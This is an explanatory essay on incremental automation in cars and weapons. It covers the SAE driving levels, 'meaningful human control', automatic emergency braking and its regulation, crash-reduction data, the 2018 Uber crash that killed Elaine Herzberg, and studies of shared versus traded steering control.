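# Gradual Automation in Cars and Weapons, and Where Human Control Ends

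## What it means for a person or a machine to be in control

Automation is the transfer of all or part of a task from a person to a machine. In road vehicles it has arrived gradually, through systems that hold a set speed, keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, correct a drift out of the lane, brake before a collision or steer into a parking space. Each has left the person in the driver's seat with a little less to do. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, compared this with military automation in a podcast interview recorded in October 2025 with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He said that cars have moved towards having no steering wheel one feature at a time, and that militaries are likewise automating separate tasks: finding targets, processing them, presenting the results to decision makers,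 and carrying out attacks with missiles and drones.

Comparing cars and weapons raises two questions. The first is whether a sharp boundary of human control can survive a long series of small steps, none of which looks like the moment when people hand over control. The second is whether weapons may follow the same path as cars when the last decision people hand over is whether to kill. Both answers depend on what counts as control, which engineers, lawyers, soldiers and philosophers define differently.

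### Tasks, functions and stages

Driving a car and carrying out an attack both consist of separable jobs, called functions, such as steering and braking or choosing a target and firing. A person delegates a function by letting a machine perform it without a human decision each time. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts functions into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A driver approaching a stopped lorry sees it, works out that the gap is shrinking too fast, decides to brake and presses the pedal. A collision warning system performs the first two stages and leaves the driver to decide and to brake. Automatic emergency braking briefly performs all four.

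An attack has the same stages. A camera on a drone collects images, software marks some of the shapes as vehicles, someone decides to destroy one of them, and a missile flies to it. Choosing the action includes target selection, the choice of which particular object or person to attack. Carrying it out may include terminal guidance, in which a munition steers itself towards the chosen target over the last part of its flight. A force can automate the collecting, sorting and flying and still leave target selection to a person. But that person chooses from what the software has marked, so automating the earlier stages can narrow the choice even when the decision formally remains human.

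Parasuraman and his co-authors argued that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, because someone who used to act now monitors the machine. They therefore wanted designers to judge each step in automation by how it affects the person's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill, as well as by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) argued that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without naming the function. Even an "autonomous car" usually leaves the destination to a person. They also warned against confusing a machine's independence with its sophistication. A more sophisticated machine does not necessarily do more on its own. A toaster and a landmine both work by a simple switch, with no person involved after activation, and they differ in risk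 only because of their tasks.

### The six levels of driving automation

The usual scale for cars comes from SAE International, an engineering association that writes voluntary standards for the vehicle industry. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, sorts automated functions into six levels by how the person and the system divide the work. The last column of its table covers the operating domain, meaning the places, speeds and conditions in which a function is designed to work.

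| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over after a failure or at the system's limits | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional automation | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
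| 4 | High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At every level, SAE International's scale of driving automation excludes decisions about where and when to travel, as well as any automation that acts only briefly. Automatic emergency braking, for example, acts in a hazardous situation, and the person then carries on driving. SAE also excludes lane keeping assistance, which corrects a car intermittently as it drifts towards the edge of its lane. SAE reasons that such systems do not change the driver's role, so a car whose only automation is emergency braking remains at Level 0. Lane centring counts because it steers continuously while it is on. It is a Level 1 function on its own and brings the car to Level 2 when combined with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance.

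Because of this exclusion, an emergency stop does not affect a car's level, even though it may be the most important event of a journey. The levels are based on how long the machine acts and what the person still has to do, not on how much depends on the act. Duration would be a poor guide for weapons, where firing also takes an instant.

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 changes the person's job more than the step from Level 1 to Level 2. Under partial automation (Level 2), the car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver must watch the road throughout and step in immediately when something goes wrong. The system can detect some objects and events, but the driver must notice those it cannot recognise or handle. Under conditional automation (Level 3), the system takes over the watching. It must also detect when it is about to leave its operating domain or has failed, and issue a takeover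 request early enough for the person to respond. Until then the person need not supervise, but must stay fit to resume driving. SAE International therefore calls functions at Levels 1 and 2 "driver support" and those from Level 3 upwards "automated driving".

SAE International can draw a line this sharp, even though the technology improves gradually, because it defines the levels by duties rather than abilities. The manufacturer assigns a level according to what it designed the function to do, and outside tests cannot conclusively establish that level. The levels are mutually exclusive, and the standard rules out fractions such as 2.5. People also keep their duties when they neglect them. A driver who ignores the road with cruise control on is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still responsible for taking over.

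Cars therefore provide one example of a bright line (a rule with a sharp boundary that leaves little to judgement) that has survived gradual technical change. The line still specifies who should be doing what, but the automation level doesn't show whether the person is actually doing it.

### "Control" and the loop

The standard deliberately avoids describing drivers or systems as having "control", and keeps the word for a few defined engineering terms. In *Controlling Humans and Machines*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2016) explains that the word means different things to different people. When the subject is an automated car, an engineer may picture a feedback circuit in which sensors and actuators adjust the vehicle in real time. A lawyer may think of a grant of authority, like the one a client gives to an agent. The public may imagine runaway cars and killer robots. "The driver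 was not in control" could therefore describe a mechanical fact, a legal status or a disaster.

Smith distinguished two further senses of control that matter for weapons. To control can mean to check, as a speed limiter checks a driver, or to commandeer. He placed human control over lethal force somewhere between the two. A soldier must do more than fail to stop an attack, but the soldier's decision to attack need not be final, since in theory a machine could also have a veto. Smith thought enthusiasm for human control might lead people to overlook the possibility of a machine veto. As a warning, he pointed out that most cars lack speed limiters and alcohol locks that could save lives, partly because people value the driver's discretion.

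A person can also have control without using it. Two international road treaties require drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. States amended one of them to accept an automated system if the driver can override it or switch it off, or if it complies with international vehicle regulations. An override is an action by which a person cancels or overpowers what the machine is doing, or the machine does the same to the person. A system meets the first condition if the driver can reach an off switch, even if the driver is doing nothing.

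Military discussion more often describes control in terms of a loop, which Scharre and Horowitz defined by how the machine's operation involves a person. With a human *in* the loop, the machine performs a function for a time, then stops and waits for human input before continuing. With a human *on* the loop, it continues by itself while someone supervises, ready to step in if it errs. With the human *out* of the loop, it performs the function and nobody can intervene.

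The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" make sense only for one function at a time. A soldier who picks out a vehicle and fires a homing missile at it is in the loop for target selection but may be out of the loop for the final steering. A weapon that attacks only targets a person has selected is semi-autonomous, however well it guides itself. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The driver of a Level 2 car is on the loop for steering and speed. Level 3 doesn't fit these categories well, because the driver is not monitoring the car but must take over when it signals.

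Senior American officers often talk of keeping humans in the loop, but, as Scharre told 80,000 Hours, that is not official US policy.

### Meaningful human control

A person can be in the loop and still have very little control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) discuss an operator whose whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. This operator helps cause the outcome but decides nothing. Others in the loop lack information or do not know what the machine can really do. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that people tend to accept passively what an automated system proposes. This creates a circular problem, because armed forces use such systems precisely where a full human assessment would take too long.

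"Meaningful human control" is the standard that people must have enough understanding, time and power over a machine to be answerable for what it does. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by the next year it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The phrase has wide support, but Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025) found that it still had no universally accepted definition and no place in existing international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict.

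Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to work out what control requires by drawing on the literature on free will. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see every reason to go out and help a person in the street and still be unable to do so. The failure originates in that person's mind, but not in a process that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted the two parts of this theory into two conditions for machines, tracking and tracing, and a system must meet both.

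**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software lie between a person and the final effect. The two philosophers adapted the test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and it concerns what the system would do if circumstances were different. The system must detect children if they are at the target, report none if there are none, and then change its behaviour as the commander's reasons change.

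A system can have a good record and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that appeared to have learned to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the software was detecting the snow, so it mistook a husky in snow for a wolf. A weapon could also succeed throughout its trials for an irrelevant reason.

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with classical control theory, which examines the causal link between a controller and a machine. Tracking concerns how closely the machine's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and goals. Those controllers may be designers, legislators or policymakers, and need not include the person at the wheel. An automated car should follow the traffic rules that public authorities have set, even if a driver interprets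 them differently. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives the example of a passenger who wants to be home in time for a football match but also wants to arrive safely. The car should obey a stop sign that he would happily ignore. Changing the surroundings can also help. A vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists, for example, might still meet the tracking condition on a road that keeps cyclists away from it.

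**Tracing** requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The person need not be acting at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choice when the crash happens, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

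The same person has to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that the commander is responsible for its use. The commander accepts the responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimates what the weapon can do. Although everyone has acted in good faith, no one satisfies the condition. Researchers call the result a responsibility gap.

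In 2018 a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, with a safety driver on board. Kozlovski argues that designating that driver, or a software engineer, as the responsible party would not be enough to achieve tracing, because the person must also be trained for the role and the system must make it feasible to act on the responsibility. SAE International's levels do not address these conditions. A Level 2 driver has a duty to watch the road, but tracing depends on whether actual drivers are able and motivated to do so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted psychological evidence on this before anyone relied on the duty.

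Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, argued that a human operator must decide on each individual attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replied that human control could be sufficient without anyone involved at that stage, provided that commanders had followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, when they decided to use the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that control does not require a person to be close to the attack in time or space, but they doubted that existing procedures would ensure control. A commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon could comply with the law in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could deactivate it at once. In 2018 they concluded that a robot able to start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful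 human control. They left open whether later weapons might be, in suitably restricted operations.

Control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, is still in control of it in this sense. The attack is deliberate, and the commander is guilty of it.

The account also has weaknesses. Someone has to decide how reliably a system must respond before it counts as tracking, and people who disagree about the relevant moral norms will disagree about whether a given system meets the condition. Kozlovski adds that reasons do not always favour one course of action over another, even when a system has found and weighed all of them. It is then unclear what a system that tracks reasons ought to do, and the person who must answer for the result may be unable to justify that choice over the alternative.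 Tracking and tracing consider the actual performance of the machine and the actual capacity of the people around it, which the SAE levels leave out. But both conditions are matters of degree and open to dispute, so neither sets a clear cutoff for control.

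## Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has done too little to prevent it. The car brakes for a second or two without anyone's approval, and the driver then carries on.

### From sensing to release

The process starts with forward-facing sensors, usually a camera, a radar or both. Radar measures distance and closing speed well but gives a poor picture of shape. A camera shows what an object looks like, but software has to estimate how far away it is. The software then classifies the object as a car, a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. The class affects the software's prediction of how the object will move. A car in the next lane will probably stay there, while a pedestrian at the kerb may step out. The software projects the object's path and the car's own path, and checks whether they meet.

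If they do, the system responds in stages. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes them in the rule that will make the technology compulsory, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). A forward collision warning first alerts the driver with a light, a sound or a vibration. If the driver does not respond, the system brakes by itself. If the driver brakes too gently, it adds force. The system releases the brakes once the danger has passed or the car has stopped, though many cars hold them briefly after stopping before leaving the driver to keep the car still.

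### The last moment to brake

Engineers measure the urgency of a situation by the *time to collision*, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, towards a stationary car 33 metres ahead, the time to collision is about 2.4 seconds. If the car ahead were moving at 30 km/h in the same direction, the gap would close at 20 km/h and the time to collision would be nearly 6 seconds.

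The distance a car needs to stop is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. On a dry road, hard braking might slow a car by 8 metres per second every second (8 m/s²):

- Stopping distance: 13.9² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 12 metres
- Time to collision at that distance: 12 ÷ 13.9 ≈ 0.87 seconds

Full braking must therefore begin about 0.87 seconds before the predicted impact. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 21 metres before touching the pedal, so they must notice the danger about 33 metres away. Emergency braking acts when the driver can no longer stop in time but the system still can, as when this driver looks up 25 metres from the stationary car.

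Braking still helps when it is too late to stop. The car in the example needs 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If it starts to brake 6 metres from the obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h. By then it has lost 30% of its speed and half of its kinetic energy, which causes much of the damage in a crash.

A driver may also be able to avoid a collision by steering. The time needed to swerve hardly depends on speed. Moving 2 metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes roughly 0.9 seconds at either 50 or 100 km/h. The time needed to brake rises with speed, and a car travelling at 100 km/h must start braking 1.7 seconds before it would hit the obstacle. For about 0.8 seconds, then, a driver at that speed may be too late to stop but still able to steer around it. A system that always braked in time to stop would interrupt drivers who were about to change lanes, while one that waited for them to steer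 would hit some obstacles it could have avoided.

### Missed braking and false braking

Every system therefore needs a threshold for how sure it must be before it brakes. If the threshold is high, the car sometimes fails to brake for a real obstacle, and if it is low, the car sometimes brakes for something harmless, such as a metal plate in the road or a vehicle parked on the outside of a bend. A driver following closely may then hit the braking car from behind. The right setting depends on how bad each error is and how often it happens.

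False braking is hard to eliminate because real emergencies are so rare. Software that reassessed the road ten times a second and wrongly detected an emergency once in a million assessments would brake for nothing about once every 28 hours of driving, while most drivers go years without a crash. Designers can require a danger to persist over several readings before the car acts, but at 50 km/h the car travels another 1.4 metres for each tenth of a second it waits, and it needs only 12 metres to stop. In the United States, hundreds of Nissan Rogue owners have complained that the car braked with nothing in front of it.

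Regulators have tried to limit both missed and false braking. The American standard, FMVSS 127, requires cars to avoid test vehicles and pedestrian dummies, and it includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that road crews lay over trenches, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. These tests cover two well-known mistakes, but they cannot establish how often a car will brake falsely over years of ordinary driving. UN Regulation 152, which applies in Europe and many other countries, also has a general rule that manufacturers must design the system to avoid braking when the driver would not recognise an impending collision. Under this rule, human judgement is still the standard for false braking, even though the system exists to help drivers who have failed to notice something.

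### When driver and car disagree

In most cars, a driver can cancel automatic braking by steering sharply or pressing the accelerator hard. UN Regulation 152 requires manufacturers to provide a way for the driver to interrupt both the warning and the braking. Any positive action that shows the driver is aware of the emergency counts, such as flooring the accelerator or using the indicator.

This override protects a driver who is already acting far better than one who is surprised by the braking. Someone halfway through a swerve can prevent or cancel the braking at once. But if the car brakes falsely at 8 m/s² and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car will have slowed by 12 m/s (43 km/h), and may have been hit from behind, before the driver cancels the braking.

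The same limit applies to the warning. UN Regulation 152 generally requires the car to warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking starts. In the 50 km/h example, that minimum would put the warning about 1.7 seconds before impact, but a driver with a 1.5-second reaction time would need it 2.4 seconds before impact. Manufacturers can make the warning come earlier, but earlier warnings are more often unnecessary, and drivers learn to ignore them.

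The two sets of rules differ on whether drivers can switch the system off. UN Regulation 152 lets manufacturers offer an off switch if it takes at least two deliberate actions to use, and the system must come back on at the next start. The American rule, FMVSS 127, bars any control whose sole purpose is to disable emergency braking, except in police vehicles. A driver may therefore override a particular intervention but may not switch the system off in advance. This restriction is notable because, as Smith observed, people value the driver's discretion.

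### The effect on crashes

The best evidence from the road comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. The non-profit MITRE runs the partnership and did the analysis. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers (model years 2015 to 2023) with police crash reports from 16 states, and identified 7.7 million vehicles that had been in a crash.

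Police reports do not show how far each car had been driven, so the analysts compared how often cars ran into the vehicle in front with how often they were hit from behind. Being hit from behind should depend mostly on how much a car is on the road, and little on whether it has AEB. If cars without AEB strike 100 vehicles for every 100 times they are struck, and cars with AEB strike 51, the estimated reduction is 49%. The analysts also adjusted for factors including the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and the age of the car.

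| Type of crash | Estimated reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear, all | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Front-to-rear, moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Front-to-rear, serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles, serious or fatal injury | 10.0% | 1.5–17.8% |

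The systems have improved, reducing all front-to-rear crashes by 45.5% in cars of model years 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6% in those of 2021 to 2023. Their smaller effect on the worst crashes may reflect high speeds and impaired drivers, which PARTS notes the systems are not designed to handle. High speed is a plausible cause because doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance, as calculated above.

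The data behind these figures show which cars left the factory with AEB, but not whether it was switched on, and they cannot separate crashes that were avoided from crashes that were made less severe. The method also assumes that AEB does not make a car more likely to be hit from behind. If sudden or false braking does cause such collisions, they would add to the comparison group and make AEB look more effective than it is. PARTS defends the assumption by citing studies that checked the method against actual mileage.

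Research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, supports the main result with a different method. It compared crashes per registered vehicle for pickup trucks with and without AEB, using police reports from 25 states between 2017 and 2020. Trucks with AEB ran into other vehicles at a 43% lower rate, according to FI Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*. This method avoids the weakness just described because it does not use struck cars for comparison.

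The benefit to pedestrians is much less certain. NHTSA cited an earlier IIHS estimate of a 25 to 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes, about three times the PARTS figure. Even that reduction is far smaller than the one for rear-end crashes. Pedestrians are smaller than cars, harder to see at night, and able to change direction in a single step.

### Voluntary fitting and the delayed American rule

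In the United States, AEB spread before any law required it. In 2016, IIHS and NHTSA brokered a commitment by 20 manufacturers to fit it to at least 95% of their cars, vans and pickups. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2 December 2026) announced that the manufacturers had met the last target, which covered vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds.

They promised modest performance. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current models do far better, but NHTSA noted that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 25 mph. FMVSS 127 requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Stopping from 62 mph takes about six times the distance needed at 25 mph. The systems must operate at up to 90 mph for vehicles. For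 pedestrians, they must operate at up to 45 mph, as Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year and gave major manufacturers until September 2029 to comply.

Industry petitioners asked for changes. In November 2024, in a second notice under the same title, NHTSA made small clarifications and corrections and denied their other requests. A court challenge followed and is now on hold, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal after public comment, although the headline of its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, made the change sound settled.

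NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that they could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. In 2024 the agency had called the technology mature enough to mandate because many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided collisions at speeds above those in its older tests. That was easier than avoiding contact in every scenario of the new standard. NHTSA is now also asking for data on how often cars brake unnecessarily and how dangerous unexpected braking is. The answers matter for whether the standard is set correctly, as well as for when it should take effect.

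Safety groups objected the same day. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, health and insurance groups, called the delay unnecessary in her *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). She argued that the 2024 rule had given the industry more than five years to comply, that three of those years remained, and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. She also found it "particularly confounding" that the government was speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

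The 90% figure does not refute the agency's technical point, since the rule demands much more than most of those systems were built to deliver. But the delay would postpone better performance where it matters most. Existing systems have achieved least in pedestrian crashes, and by NHTSA's own count, 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the system, was in the driver's seat. The fullest account is the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and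 Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame.

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph and was about 107 metres away. The software then kept changing its classification of her, mostly based on data from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
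|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
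| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it never detected that something was moving steadily across the road. The design also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

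The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second while it checked that the danger was real or the operator took over. The company told investigators that it feared false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The system did not alert Vasquez when that second began. After the second ended, the software was designed to brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, with 0.2 seconds left. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

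Uber's limits on braking made it impossible for the car to stop in time. The company capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and also capped how quickly braking could build up, so reaching the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds. Police estimated that the Volvo's brakes could achieve about 9 m/s² on that road, enough to stop the car from 43 mph in roughly 21 metres. Herzberg was about 22 metres away when the software recognised the emergency. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her if it had braked fully at once, but at a low speed.

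The car also had a second emergency system, installed by Volvo at the factory. Uber's modifications disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system active and no response from the driver. The car avoided her in 17 of them, usually because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which favours Volvo. But Thatcham Research, a British laboratory, repeated the scenario on a track with a standard XC90 and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

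Both automatic safeguards were disabled or restrained, so the plan depended on Vasquez. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and glanced towards the bottom of the centre console 23 times in the three minutes before the impact. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Assuming the reaction time and braking used earlier, a driver at 44 mph needs about 54 metres to stop, and Vasquez had a clear view from twice that distance.

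The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. Uber had put two people in each car until late 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person. A camera filmed the operators, but managers seldom reviewed the recordings. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* adds that Uber could not produce records of when it had checked for phone use.

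In *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2019) writes that the car was in theory a Level 2 vehicle on the SAE scale, but its driver behaved as though it were Level 3. The Level 2 label is debatable, because the SAE standard classifies a system by what it is designed to do, and Uber was designing this one to drive its mapped routes by itself. Chesterman is still right that putting a person in the seat satisfied the legal expectation that a car has a driver, but did not enable that person to act as an emergency brake.

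Uber resumed testing nine months later, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car whose attention was monitored in real time. It left Volvo's emergency braking on, after changing the frequency of its own radars and deciding which system's commands took priority. It also removed the one-second suppression and allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable. According to the NTSB, Uber said that false alarms had not increased. But Uber was now testing at a much lower speed, where a car needs less distance to stop and the software can wait longer before acting, so the result does not show that the original worry was groundless at 45 mph.

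In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The criminal case dealt only with Vasquez, the last safeguard to fail, although Uber had decided months earlier how the car would brake and how many people would monitor it.

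## Lane keeping and hands-free steering

Steering assistance, like automatic braking, began with warnings and brief corrections. Manufacturers then extended it until a car could steer itself for an entire motorway journey. The driver still had a formal duty to watch the road, even though the work of driving had changed a great deal.

### From a warning to hands-free driving

A lane-departure warning uses a camera behind the windscreen to find the lane markings. Software estimates the car's distance from the nearest marking and divides it by the car's sideways speed, which gives the time until the car crosses the line. A car that points one degree off the direction of the road at 100 km/h drifts sideways at about half a metre per second. If its wheels are half a metre from the marking, it will leave the lane in about one second. The system beeps or shakes the steering wheel but leaves all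 the steering to the driver, so UN Regulation 79, the international rule on steering equipment, does not cover it.

Lane departure prevention also moves the car back into its lane. As the car reaches the marking, a motor turns the steering slightly or the brakes slow the wheels on one side, and the system stops once the car is back in its lane. Under Regulation 79, this is a corrective steering function and may act only for a limited time. A visual signal must accompany each correction, and in a passenger car a sound must follow if the correction lasts longer than 10 seconds. A sound is also required when the system corrects the car twice within three minutes and the driver has not steered during the correction, since this suggests that the driver has stopped steering. The driver must be able to override the system with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly what it takes to lift 5 kilograms.

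Lane centring steers continuously, comparing the car's position with the middle of the lane many times a second and adjusting the wheel. Combined with adaptive cruise control, it counts as partial automation (Level 2), so the driver must still watch the road. Regulation 79 also requires the driver to keep holding the wheel. If the driver lets go, a visual warning must appear within 15 seconds and a sound must start within 30. The system must switch itself off within 30 seconds of the sound starting, which leaves nobody steering if the driver still hasn't taken the wheel. At 100 km/h, the car could travel about 1.7 kilometres between the driver letting go and the system switching off.

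Hands-free systems steer much like other lane-centring systems, but they check the driver's attention with a camera instead of requiring hands on the wheel. Ford's BlueCruise works hands-free only on highways the company has approved, and a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers systems that control steering and speed together while the driver remains responsible. It requires them to monitor whether the driver is engaged, issue increasingly urgent warnings, and stop the car if the driver does not respond. It also bars manufacturers from misleading customers about what a system can do. The original version of the regulation still required hands on the wheel, so Ford needed exemptions to offer BlueCruise in Europe. The United States has no comprehensive federal guidelines for partial automation, according to the NTSB's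 *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

### Sharing the wheel or trading it

Under *shared control*, the driver and the system act on the steering wheel at the same time. The driver feels the system's pull and can follow or resist it, and the car responds to the combined force. Under *traded control*, only one of them steers at a time. If the driver turns the wheel firmly enough, the system stops steering and resumes later.

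IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* explains that BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver adjusts the car's position within the lane, while General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop centring the car when the driver does this. A system that yields to a light touch is less precise and lets the car wander a little within its lane. But drivers notice the wandering and rely on the system less, according to research that the NTSB cites, which may keep them more attentive. Hands-free driving removes this benefit because drivers have to hold the wheel to feel anything.

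*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Its 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual reality headsets and repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-lane rural road. The car held 50 km/h, so the participants controlled only the steering. Each drove once manually, four times under shared control and four times under traded control. In every automated drive, the system failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, whom the car would hit unless the participant intervened.

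The experimenters recorded how people steered. After each drive, they asked them to rate from 1 to 10 how much they felt in control, responsible, safe, and understood by the car. They had predicted eight differences in behaviour between the two arrangements and found four of them. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
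|---|---|
| Reaction time after the failure | Shorter by 1.33 |
| Strongest force the driver applied | Lower by 0.57 |
| Minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer by 0.35 |
| Number of takeovers | Higher by 1.37 |
| Conflict between driver and system, steering reversals, smoothness, deviation from the planned path | No clear difference |

The two largest differences depend partly on how the start of a reaction or takeover was defined. Under shared control, it was when the driver's force opposed the system's, while under traded control it was when the driver pushed hard enough to switch the system off. A driver already holding the wheel can oppose the system almost at once. Time to collision doesn't depend on these definitions, and the advantage of shared control on that measure was much smaller.

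Participants also tended to rate shared control higher for control, cooperation, safety and trust, although George and colleagues treated these comparisons as exploratory. Ratings of responsibility were high under both arrangements. The data supported only one of the 15 links the researchers had predicted between behaviour and ratings, which was that people felt less understood by the car when they had to steer against it. The car was following a pre-recorded path and could not respond to anyone's intentions. People who reacted more slowly to the failure also reported more control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A driver's feeling of control is therefore weak evidence that the driver has it. The experiment did not directly test whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions.

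The sample was small and came mostly from a university. The traded-control system gave no audible warnings or takeover requests, though a commercial system might. Above all, the experimenters told participants to expect errors, and every automated drive lasted less than two minutes and included one. On a real motorway, a driver may supervise for hours before anything goes wrong.

### Why supervising is harder than driving

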